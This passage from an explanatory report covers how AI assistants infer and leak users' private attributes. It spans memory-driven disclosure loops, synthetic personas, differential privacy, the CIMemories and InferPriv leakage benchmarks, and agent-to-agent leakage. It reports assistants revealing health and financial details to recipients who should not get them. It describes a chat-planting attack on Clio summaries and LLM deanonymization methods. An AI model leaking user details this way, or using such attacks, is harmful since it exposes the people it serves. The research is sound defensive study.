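Wang and colleagues checked the simulation against transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about nine attributes in both, but the attributes differed. It guessed mental health conditions in 57.5% of real sessions and 97.5% of simulated ones, and income in 10.4% of real sessions and 3.3% of simulated ones. The transcripts came without profiles, so the accuracy of these guesses is unknown. If it were the same as in the simulation, expected exposure in the real sessions would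 be about 0.55 for conditions and 0.04 for income. Exposure would still be about 14 times as high for conditions as for income, compared with about 74 times in the simulation.

### How memory draws out more

An assistant with memory can also act on its guesses, and so affect what the user says next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated this with 300 users, each given 24 attributes from one respondent to a US census survey. Every user had 80 sessions with a support agent. The system summarised the sessions in both versions of the simulation, but the agent could consult earlier summaries in only one. A model then tried to infer the attributes from each set of summaries. The two sets could differ only because the conversations had gone differently.

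Averaged over four models, the summaries revealed 59% of the attributes when the agent used its memory and 53% when it did not. The gap was modest, and most of the leakage occurred even without memory. But the gap generally widened over the sessions, and it was slightly larger when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, read the same summaries and recovered 66% of the attributes with memory and 59% without.

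Kaneko and colleagues traced the difference to a feedback loop that Dana could easily enter. The system has noted from her questions about insulin vials that she may be rationing. Weeks later she asks for a grocery budget, and the assistant offers one "since you're stretching your insulin". Dana wants the budget, so she ignores the remark. The next summary records the rationing again, now with her apparent agreement, and the assistant is more likely to mention it in future.

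The simulated users behaved this way too. In their opening messages, before the agent had replied, they stated attributes outright at about the same rate whether or not the agent had memory. In later messages they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. Most of the extra disclosures confirmed something the agent had carried over from an earlier session.

To test whether the loop was self-reinforcing, the researchers edited the agent's replies for ten sessions, deleting every mention of some attributes and leaving mentions of others in place. Users then stated 58 per 1,000 of the unedited attributes for the first time, but only 37 per 1,000 of the edited ones. This reduction was 2.3 times what the researchers had predicted from the effect of each deleted mention on the user's next message. The rest of the reduction came from losing later mentions that the deleted ones would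 have prompted.

A small pilot suggests that people respond similarly. Eight participants talked to an assistant about their own lives for 30 sessions, with its memory switched on or off every five sessions. They were told not to state any of eight attributes, but by the end the model had worked out between three and six of them for each person. For every participant, it made more of its first correct guesses while memory was on. Seven of the eight had at least one attribute exposed that they didn't remember stating. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

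The most effective remedy was a short instruction to the agent not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm an attribute unless the user had raised it. Leakage dropped to roughly the level without memory, and the answers stayed as helpful. The instruction was less effective against some stronger models. When Kimi K3 read the summaries from one of the agents, it recovered 62% of attributes if the agent had ordinary memory, 58% if the agent also had the instruction, and 53% if the agent had no memory.

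### When the guess is wrong

Anyone who acts on a wrong guess treats the user as somebody else, even though the true fact stays hidden. Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In the sanitised histories, Llama misidentified 165 of 360 women as men and 56 of 697 men as women. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Of its 200 wrong answers about country, 113 named the United States or the United Kingdom.

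Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses. The explanations tended to treat technical skill as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. A model's explanations do not always reflect how it reached its answers, but here the errors are the ones those stereotypes would produce.

Correcting an error can reveal what the user was trying to keep private. Suppose Dana's insulin questions were really about a camping trip. If she replies that she has plenty of insulin at home, she confirms that she uses it. When Kaneko and colleagues had simulated users withhold their attributes, the users rarely corrected wrong values, which often reappeared in later predictions.

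Refusing to discuss the subject didn't protect users either. Users without health insurance declined to talk about insurance more often than those who had it, and after a refusal the model was more likely to guess "uninsured". This made its guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured users. The same happened with citizenship, disability and low income.

More accurate models would make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also expose more people. A woman whom Llama misclassified as a man would get a correct profile and lose any privacy the error had given her, without having asked for either change.

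### What people expect and accept

People are poor at recognising which personal attributes a language model can infer from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short synthetic comments, each of which revealed one of eight attributes, and asked them which attributes a model could infer. Participants identified the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers. The researchers then told them the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of these rewrites worked, compared with half of ChatGPT's.

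The most common mistake was rewording the sentence without removing the clue. In one comment, the writer described getting more respect for driving people around, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed "driving" to "giving people rides", but the model could still infer the job. Replacing a specific detail with a vaguer one worked more often. Some of the clues that participants missed may have been reasonable to overlook, because driving people around is weak evidence of someone's job.

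In one study, people who were shown inferences about themselves reported more curiosity than distress. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions from users' own ChatGPT histories, and had 18 people rate 215 of its inferences. Participants considered 77% accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were mostly daily users, familiar with AI and willing to give a research tool their chat history, so the public may be less comfortable.

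Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort rating of 1.7. Participants also objected to some correct inferences because they saw no reason for the system to know that information. Comfort also varied with who used the inference, averaging 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person.

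These two studies help explain why someone who agrees to share a fact has not agreed to share everything that can be inferred from it. Dana can't agree to a disclosure she doesn't know she is making. The amount she discloses can also grow after she agrees, because a stronger model can later extract more from the same record, as Gemini did from the simulated users' summaries.

Why a user shared something also matters. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants did not regard typing a prompt as permission to turn it into a lasting claim about them. One had used the tool to brainstorm about acting for a business class assignment, and it listed acting as a personal interest.

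One objection to banning such inferences is that people routinely make them about one another, and an assistant that never did so would be useless or even dangerous. If Dana asks how long insulin keeps and a month later asks about fasting, she needs the assistant to connect the two. A strict rule against raising traits that the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat could stop it from asking whether she takes insulin, which is what matters most here.

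A workable compromise would let the assistant use an inference to answer the current question, but require Dana's approval before saving or sharing it. Monteiro and colleagues propose similar controls, which would show the messages behind each inference and let users correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Whatever the legal status of an inferred diagnosis, Dana could then see that the assistant had turned a question about a camping trip into a note about rationing insulin, and delete the note before a lender saw it.

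## When a synthetic persona can be traced to a real person

A company with thousands of profiles like Dana's may want to share them with researchers or use them to train another model. Replacing the profiles with synthetic personas doesn't necessarily protect the people in them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly at Google, calls the idea that synthetic data are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception". Whether a persona can expose someone depends mainly on what its developer made it from.

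### Three ways to make a persona

A developer can invent personas without using anyone's records. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took first names from a US Social Security list, built a profile around each name, and had language models write documents about the invented people, such as a bill for psychotherapy. This produced 1.4 million records. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) used hand-written rules instead. Its program plans a household first, then fills in ages, jobs, addresses, salaries and credit scores that fit together. The released dataset contains 100,000 invented adults across eight countries.

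A synthetic persona has no real records to leak, but it can match a real person by coincidence. Kim and colleagues used an AI research tool to search the web for people matching 100 of their profiles. It reported possible matches for 15 and exact matches for three, but the team checked these by hand and found that details such as age and contact information didn't fit. A larger check of 1,000 profiles found no matches. These searches can only find people who have left traces online, and someone like Dana may have left none.

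Selvam and Ghosh compared their personas with about 684,000 well-known people in Wikidata, a public database, and got 342 hits on a name combined with a birth year or birth city. Their lookup method gives a false match roughly once in 10,000 tries, which would explain perhaps 20 of the hits, so most of these personas probably did share those details with a real person by coincidence. The personas' debts are made up, so a match leaks nothing about the namesake, but it could still hurt them if someone believed the debts were real.

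Generating personas from real customer or patient records is riskier. The developer trains a generator on the records and then samples new personas from it. Ideally the generator learns only general patterns, such as how debt varies with income, but it can also memorise individual records and reproduce them exactly or nearly so. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, warn that the most useful synthetic data often carries this risk.

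The third method is to build a digital twin, a simulation of a particular person. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) distinguishes digital twins from simulations of whole populations. To answer questions about money as Dana would, a twin has to reflect her $14,000 debt, so anyone who can question it and knows whom it imitates can learn about the debt.

### What can leak from real records

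For *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues convened a panel of privacy experts to agree on how to test synthetic data. They distinguish three kinds of disclosure: of a person's membership of a dataset, of their attributes and of their identity.

Suppose a diabetes clinic trains a generator on its patients' records and publishes the synthetic patients it produces. A lender who works out that Dana's record was in the training data learns that she has diabetes, even if no synthetic patient resembles her. Working this out is called membership inference, and it is possible because a generator often fits its training records slightly better than similar records outside the training data. An attacker who already knows a good deal about Dana can look for signs of this closer fit.

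Attribute disclosure means learning something new about a person from the synthetic data. If the lender knows Dana's age, job and town, and nearly all the synthetic patients who share them owe more than $10,000, the lender will guess that she does too. Suppose the lender could guess her debt bracket correctly 30% of the time from synthetic data made without her record, and 80% of the time with it. Her record accounts for the extra 50 percentage points. The other 30% comes from what people like her have in common, and she couldn't have prevented it by staying out of the dataset. Pilgram and colleagues recommend measuring attribute disclosure against a baseline like the 30% here.

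Re-identification attaches a name to a record, often through a rare combination of traits, such as the age, town and diagnosis that singled Dana out earlier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic findings that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

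Tests on synthetic health data have sometimes found very little leakage. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research*, simulated attackers linked records in 8 of 1,546 cases (0.5%) and singled out patients in 0.4% to 5% of cases, depending on how many attributes they combined. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports that membership inference did no better than guessing for four diseases and two types of generator.

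These results suggest that synthetic records don't always reveal their sources. But they are averages, which can hide the people most at risk. If an attack always succeeded against one patient with a very rare combination of traits and never against the other 1,545, its success rate would be below 0.1%. Many developers don't test for privacy risks at all. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a systematic review, found that only 53% of studies addressed privacy concerns.

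The most common tests measure how similar synthetic records are to real ones, and Pilgram's panel advised against using them alone to report privacy. A synthetic patient who matches Dana's age, sex and blood type may reveal nothing, since thousands of people share those traits, while one who differs from her in twenty trivial details may reveal a lot if it shares her town, diagnosis and exact debt. According to *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, there is no robust way to certify that synthetic data differ enough from the originals to be anonymous, which matters for the legal tests covered later.

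### Identifying people from text

Older re-identification methods needed structured data, such as film ratings, or a skilled investigator with plenty of time. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could re-identify people from ordinary posts. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from accounts whose owners they already knew, then had the models try to match the accounts to their owners. Recall is the share of people the system identified correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were right.

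| Task | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of an account on Hacker News, a technology forum, by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' older and newer comments | 5,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

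On the LinkedIn task, an older method adapted from research on Netflix ratings had a recall of only 0.1%. The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person.

People who shared more were much easier to find. In the film forums, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates gave only modest protection. On the LinkedIn task, also at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

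Real recall is probably lower than these figures. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. The Reddit tests also split one account in two. The closest evidence on conversations with AI comes from interviews with scientists, which Anthropic's AI conducted and the company published with partial redactions. The researchers tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had named nine correctly and two wrongly, though they couldn't be certain of the matches. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish papers about their work.

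A persona that keeps a real customer's job history, illnesses and hobbies but drops the name is much like these accounts after the researchers had cleaned them. The danger is greatest when a persona derives from one customer's record. If a generator mixes traits from many customers, there may be no single person to find.

Some companies summarise many people's chats together instead. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to strip personal details from chats with Claude, group similar chats and write a short summary of each group. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make these summaries reveal another user's diagnosis by adding their own chats to the pool. They ran a local copy of Clio on real chats from a public collection, mixed with 100 invented medical chats. The outsider knew each target's age, gender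 and at least one symptom.

With one open model, the attack extracted a diagnosis from 65% of the medical chats, and the diagnosis was almost always correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it extracted a diagnosis from 17%, and all were correct. Larger pools gave more protection. With Claude models, an outsider who knew five symptoms could extract a diagnosis from 26% of the medical chats in a pool of 1,000 chats, but from 2% in a pool of 100,000. The 2% rests on only a couple of test chats, and Clio normally handles larger pools than that. These tests also left out Clio's final step, in which a model checks the summaries for personal details. Annamalai and colleagues tested that step separately and found that it missed major leaks.

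Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. An outside audit of Clio failed to re-identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it didn't consider an attacker who plants chats. The underlying problem is that nobody can say in advance how much a summary might reveal about one person unless the system uses differential privacy, which sets a limit.

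### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains Dana's record and the other doesn't. A procedure for making synthetic data is differentially private if any output is nearly as likely from one dataset as from the other. For a procedure M, any two such datasets D and D′, and any set of outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. Many practical methods add a tiny term, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. This term is roughly the probability that the limit fails.

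Random noise provides the protection. Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many 46-year-olds in Dana's town have type 1 diabetes. The true count is 1 with her record and 0 without it. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise is typically as large as the difference Dana makes, so a published figure of 0.8 is weak evidence that her record is in the data. At ε = 8, the average size is only 0.125, so a figure of 0.9 nearly confirms it.

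The definition also limits how far an observer's suspicion can grow. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 1% chance that Dana's record is in the data, or odds of 1 to 99. Whatever the clinic publishes is at most e^ε times as likely with her record as without it, so seeing it can multiply the lender's odds by at most e^ε. The odds can rise to about 2.72 to 99 (a 2.7% chance) at ε = 1, and to about 2,981 to 99 (97%) at ε = 8.

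| ε | Largest increase in the odds | Highest suspicion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

These are upper bounds that hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Someone who has only the synthetic data will usually learn much less.

Experts disagree about which values of ε are acceptable. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. Pilgram's panel agreed that ε adequately measures disclosure only when it is close to 0, and that developers should otherwise test differentially private data like any other synthetic data. For diagnoses and debts, the panel's position seems safer. A guarantee that allows a suspicion to rise from 1% to 97% rules out very little, so most of the evidence of safety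 has to come from testing.

The value of ε also means little unless the developer states what counts as one record. Dana might make 600 card payments a year. A guarantee that covers a single payment can hide one visit to the pharmacy, but not that she goes every month. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend treating everything from one user as one record wherever possible.

Differential privacy limits how much removing one person's record can change the output. It can't protect the subject of a digital twin in this way, because a twin of Dana has to depend heavily on Dana's record.

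### Capital One's test

In *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators*, Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at the US bank Capital One tried to combine a formal privacy guarantee with the detail that language models can add. Their approach, "Profile-then-Simulate", condensed about 24 million card transactions by 2,000 people into one profile per person, with 27 attributes such as income, debt and the share of spending that went on food. They then used these profiles to generate differentially private personas. In a simulator called *PersonaLedger* (2026), a language model proposed transactions for each persona and a conventional program enforced financial rules. The simulator received only the protected personas, so this step did not weaken the privacy guarantee any further.

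For comparison, the team also generated transactions directly with an established statistical method. They trained a fraud detector on each synthetic dataset and tested it on transactions held back from the original data. The fraud score in the table is the probability that the detector ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The distribution error ranges from 0 (a perfect match with the original proportions) to 1.

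| ε | Fraud score, personas | Fraud score, direct | Distribution error, personas | Distribution error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The fraud score for the persona-based data was highest at ε = 1, even though weaker privacy should have made the data more useful. Bouzid and colleagues conclude that the language model's assumptions about typical customers harmed the data more than the privacy noise did. About 80% of the people in the generated data were retired, compared with about 50% in the original, and purchases clustered between 9am and 2pm.

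The fraud scores are a less fair comparison than the distribution errors. The persona-based detector was trained on about 5,000 transactions, roughly 150 of them fraudulent, while the direct one was trained on 80,000, a quarter of them fraudulent. The values of ε don't seem comparable either. The privacy guarantee for the personas covers a whole customer, whereas the one for direct synthesis appears to cover a single transaction. If so, ε = 1 per transaction guarantees only ε = 50 for the average customer, because the 80,000 transactions came from about 1,600 customers, or 50 each on average. The direct method's better results may therefore have come with much weaker protection.

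This test put no real customers at risk, because the "original" transactions came from a public simulation. In slides on *Profile-then-Simulate*, Bouzid (2026) recommends direct synthesis for tables with fewer than about 20 columns and language models for profiles with 50 or more attributes. The experiment didn't include profiles that large, so the advantage of language models for them is still a hypothesis.

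### People the guarantee never covered

Capital One's guarantee would cover customers whose data was used to create the personas, but not people whose details were in the language model's original training data. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022) states that training a model privately on a second dataset gives "absolutely no privacy" to people whose data is in the first. The bank could therefore keep its promise to its customers and still expose someone else, for example if a persona included a phone number that person had once posted on a health forum.

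Invented personas can also be traced to real people if a language model writes them, because the model may reproduce details from web pages it has memorised. A program like ProfileFoundry has no memorised web pages to reproduce, since it builds people from rules and lists.

In *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data*, Priyanshu and Maurya report a possible example. They found over 100 possible names and more than 20 phone numbers in 1,034 synthetic financial texts that the company Gretel had released with ε = 8. In several cases they verified that a name, phone number and email address belonged to the same real person.

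The generator had learned from public filings by US companies, so these contact details may not have been secret. It is still unclear why they appeared. A privacy guarantee of ε = 8 permits a lot of leakage. According to *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* (Maurya and Priyanshu, 2025), the guarantee also covered only one document at a time. Companies file several documents a year, and for a contact who appears in five of them, the guarantee would weaken to ε = 40. The details could also have come from Phi-3, the model Gretel had adapted. Maurya's abstract for the same talk does not settle the question.

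### Privacy against realism

Invented personas avoid most of these leaks, but they can be poor guides to real populations. Kim and colleagues assigned ages and income classes at random with equal probability, so their dataset has far more very old people than any real country. Selvam and Ghosh tried to match real figures for age, sex, education and marital status, but the average error exceeded their target in all five countries they checked. They didn't check how traits combine, so their personas can't be used to estimate how often diabetes and card debt occur together.

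Language models also add stereotypes to the personas they write. *A Tale of Two Identities* compares 1,512 personas from three models with descriptions written by people, and finds that the models overemphasised race and used too much culturally coded language. An assistant that handles these stereotyped personas well may do worse with real users.

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares generated personas with the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. By one measure of distance, personas that started from a real reviewer's history were about 30 times closer to real preferences than personas written freely, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real preferences. A developer who uses real histories may therefore take on the privacy risk and still end up with personas that are too similar to one another.

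This lack of realism hardly matters for many tests. If a developer wants to find out whether an assistant warns a user with diabetes about fasting, Dana's details need to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't matter how common people like her are. An invented persona is the safer choice for such tests.

A bank that wants to know how many of its customers with diabetes fall behind on credit card payments needs real records, because invented personas would only reflect what the developer or the model had assumed. It doesn't necessarily need personas, since a single count from those records, with noise added, would answer the question and expose less than a whole synthetic population.

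People with rare combinations of traits are the hardest to represent in synthetic data. A strong privacy guarantee prevents any one customer from visibly changing the output, so the synthetic data will tend to leave out someone like the only 46-year-old with type 1 diabetes in a town. A developer who wants to test an assistant on a person like this will usually have to make up the persona.

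## How assistants reveal profile details to the wrong recipient

An assistant can reveal Dana's private details even when no one is looking for them, unlike the leaks described so far, which require someone to seek out the information, such as a lender who links records or an attacker who probes a dataset. This can happen during a routine task because the assistant has access to her profile when it writes to other people on her behalf.

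Suppose Dana wants to replace her $14,000 of card debt with a cheaper loan, and asks her assistant to write to a loan officer. The model receives her income, debts, town and diabetes in one list, followed by the task. It writes a letter that includes her $48,000 income and card balance, which the loan officer needs, but it also adds: "Managing type 1 diabetes means steady insulin costs, but I have never missed a payment." This sentence makes Dana sound responsible, but it reveals to the lender a condition she had mentioned only to get advice on fasting.

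Nobody attacked the system, and nothing in the list of profile details marked the user's diabetes as off limits for this recipient. A filter that blocked all health information would also leave out details that her doctor needs in her next letter, so the model has to decide whether each fact is appropriate to share with each recipient.

### The CIMemories test

CIMemories measures how well models make that judgement. Mireshghallah and colleagues, at Meta, invented ten profiles averaging 147 facts each. A program supplied names, ages and addresses. A language model then added facts about three events in each person's life, such as a divorce or a promotion, across nine areas including money, health and housing. The team wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan, negotiating a lease with a landlord or explaining symptoms to emergency room staff.

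GPT-5 made roughly 70,000 judgements about which facts belong in which message. It answered ten times in each of three roles taken from well-known surveys of privacy attitudes: a person who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who weighs the costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed. A typical task ended up with about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

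Each model gets two scores. Violation is the share of facts that the model reveals, at least once across all tasks and runs, to a recipient who shouldn't have them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that its messages include. The scores need to be read together, because a model could avoid every violation by sharing nothing or get perfect completeness by sharing everything.

Violation can only rise with use. If a model has probability p of mentioning Dana's diabetes in any one letter to a lender, and the letters are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n letters is

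1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Over 40 letters it reaches 87%.

GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of facts on one task and 9.6% over 40 tasks. Running each task five times raised the latter figure to 25.1%. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five independent runs would have raised it to about 40%, so some facts are probably much more prone to leak than others. The 9.6% figure is closer to ordinary use, since few people have an assistant repeat the same task five times.

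The other models in the test also date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Violation, five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the leaks were strange. One message to a human resources department included the court case number of the user's divorce. Another, to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. A loan application, the case closest to Dana's, included the applicant's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

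More often, the model chose the right subject but included too much detail about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five runs it also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. For example, Dana's loan officer needs to know how much she owes on her cards, but not which pharmacy she used them at.

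Leaks also increased as profiles grew. When the researchers added irrelevant facts and held the number of necessary ones constant, violations rose steadily while the completeness of the messages stayed flat.

### How far to trust the scores

Ten profiles is a small sample, and models did most of the writing, labelling and scoring. Mireshghallah and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models label information as private about as often as people do, or more often. If GPT-5 was stricter than most people, some of the violations are disclosures that a real user wouldn't mind. The prompt may also have encouraged leaks, because it copied a ChatGPT format that includes an instruction to consider memories when writing the response.

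Other choices lower the count. The researchers left out every case where the three attitudes disagreed, which removed more than a third of the facts from a typical task. The scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, counted a fact only if the message stated its entire value, so it would not have counted a letter saying that Dana "manages a chronic condition". This rule probably lowers completeness too, since a letter that rounded her income might get no credit for mentioning it.

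The CIMemories results may be difficult to reproduce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because many CIMemories facts make sense only alongside others and partly because a large share of the released labels are empty. Some of the empty labels may be cases where the attitudes disagreed.

The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often real assistants reveal details to the wrong recipient, but they are better evidence that these models could not reliably separate what a recipient needed from the other information the models had been given.

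### Whether a complete letter has to leak

GPT-4o leaked the least and also left out the most, which suggests a trade-off between privacy and completeness. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave GPT-5 prompts with different degrees of caution. The strictest prompt was to include only the absolute minimum and to put privacy first. Violations fell, but so did completeness, because the model mostly wrote less. In Dana's case, the model could leave both her diabetes and her income out of the letter, and the loan officer would then write back to ask for her income.

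However, the trade-off doesn't always hold. GPT-5 was almost as complete as Qwen3 32B with just over a third as many violations, and Mistral 7B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Of two versions of one Qwen model, the one that reasoned before answering leaked less and was about as complete. A model can improve on both measures if it can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, an ability that a general instruction to be careful doesn't give it.

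Training might reduce these disclosures. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* discusses a method that trains models to reason about whether a disclosure fits its setting. With only 700 invented examples, the method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without hurting task performance. But *It Takes Two* (2026) tested it on CIMemories with a small Qwen model and found a violation rate of about 21% after 48 tasks, not far below the untrained model's 26%. The paper's own training method kept the rate under 5%, but that result is hard to interpret without a completeness score, because a model could also lower its violation rate by saying less.

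*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful, even on data with no harmful examples, can make it worse at withholding information that doesn't belong in a given context. In one of the paper's examples, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains its assistant to be more helpful would therefore need to test again whether the assistant withholds such details.

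### Replies that give a condition away without naming it

Suppose a colleague booking Dana's hotel for a work conference asks for her preferences. Her assistant never writes the word "diabetes", but it requests a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. CIMemories would count no violation, even though the colleague can probably guess that Dana has diabetes.

*InferPriv* tests for this problem and provides the best available evidence on newer models. Each of its ten invented people has 27 harmless memories. The researchers add three records that point to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress, and ask the assistant to reply to a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. They combine the ten people with ten traits and ten tasks and exclude implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, which leaves 950 cases. The scores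 cover only the 98 trait-task pairs in which the reply didn't need to reflect the trait.

A second model then reads the reply and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private traits. Some guesses would be right by luck or because of the harmless memories, so the researchers repeat the test without the three sensitive records and subtract the success rate of that run. They generate five replies per case and count a leak if any of the five reveals the trait.

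| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt was an instruction not to overshare and to include only details the recipient needed. With it, three of the five models almost never named the trait. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than CIMemories because the model has to protect one sensitive trait instead of dozens of facts. The prompt was much less effective at stopping models from giving clues. For instance, a request for less salt suggested high blood pressure, and a remark about what "works best for my budget" suggested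 a low income.

Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason also made it name the trait less often, but did not make the trait much harder to guess. Under the ordinary prompt, it named the trait in 18.1% of cases at low effort and 4.9% at high effort, while the share of cases in which the second model could guess the trait fell only from 45.8% to 39.8%. Removing the trait's name from the memories also made little difference to guessing. Under the privacy prompt, the second model's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases with the original records and 20.6% with records that described the same insulin and sensors but left out the word "diabetes".

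The figures overstate the risk of a single reply, because they count a case as a leak if any of its five replies leaks. If GPT-6.1 Sol leaks in 25.2% of cases, its rate for one reply could range from roughly 5%, if only one reply in each of those cases leaks, to 25%, if all five do. The guessing model was also told to look for private traits, which a hotel clerk usually doesn't do, though a colleague who has noticed Dana checking her phone before lunch might guess them without being told to look.

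The privacy prompt barely reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's task completion rate, from 95.1% to 94.8%. But this rate measures whether the assistant respects needs that the memories state explicitly, such as a vegetarian diet or a scheduling conflict. In the scored pairs, asking for a refrigerator earns no credit, so the test doesn't measure what Dana loses if the assistant stops asking for one. *InferPriv* offers a better solution for this case, which is to ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why, since many guests want one for drinks.

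Some leaks may be invisible even to an attentive reader. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies whether particular memories had been in the model's input. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the memories that were present, compared with 8.2% for a model that looked only for explicit mentions. The experiment covered 15 memories from a single CIMemories profile, and training the classifier required many replies from the same model. A loan officer is unlikely to train such a classifier, but a company that receives thousands of letters written by the same assistant might.

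### When the recipient is another agent

Dana's assistant may also deal with other software. Companies and researchers are building agents, assistants that carry out tasks over many steps and can negotiate or plan with other people's agents. An agent has more chances to reveal too much in a conversation than in a single letter.

Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench to measure how assistants reveal private details to the wrong recipient, and tested eight models on more than 300 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a woman is having chemotherapy and her friends are planning a hike. Her health agent tells her social agent that she needs a short, shaded route, and the social agent passes this on to the friends without mentioning cancer. A model scores each conversation by the share of private facts revealed, whether stated or implied. In the results below, the agents had no privacy instructions.

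| Situation | Lowest leakage among the models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agents for different parts of life work together | 40% | 67% |
| An agent deals with another person | 21% | 30% |
| Two users' agents deal with each other | 14% | 29% |
| Group chat | 16% | 30% |
| A coordinator collects information from several people | 6% | 20% |
| Agents compete for the same thing | 8% | 10% |

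The scoring differs slightly between situations, but the first row clearly stands out. It is directly relevant to assistants that handle both health and money, because using separate health and finance agents doesn't by itself keep the two kinds of information separate. Some of these leaks may have stayed among a user's own agents, which would make them less serious than leaks to another person. Competition made agents disclose less.

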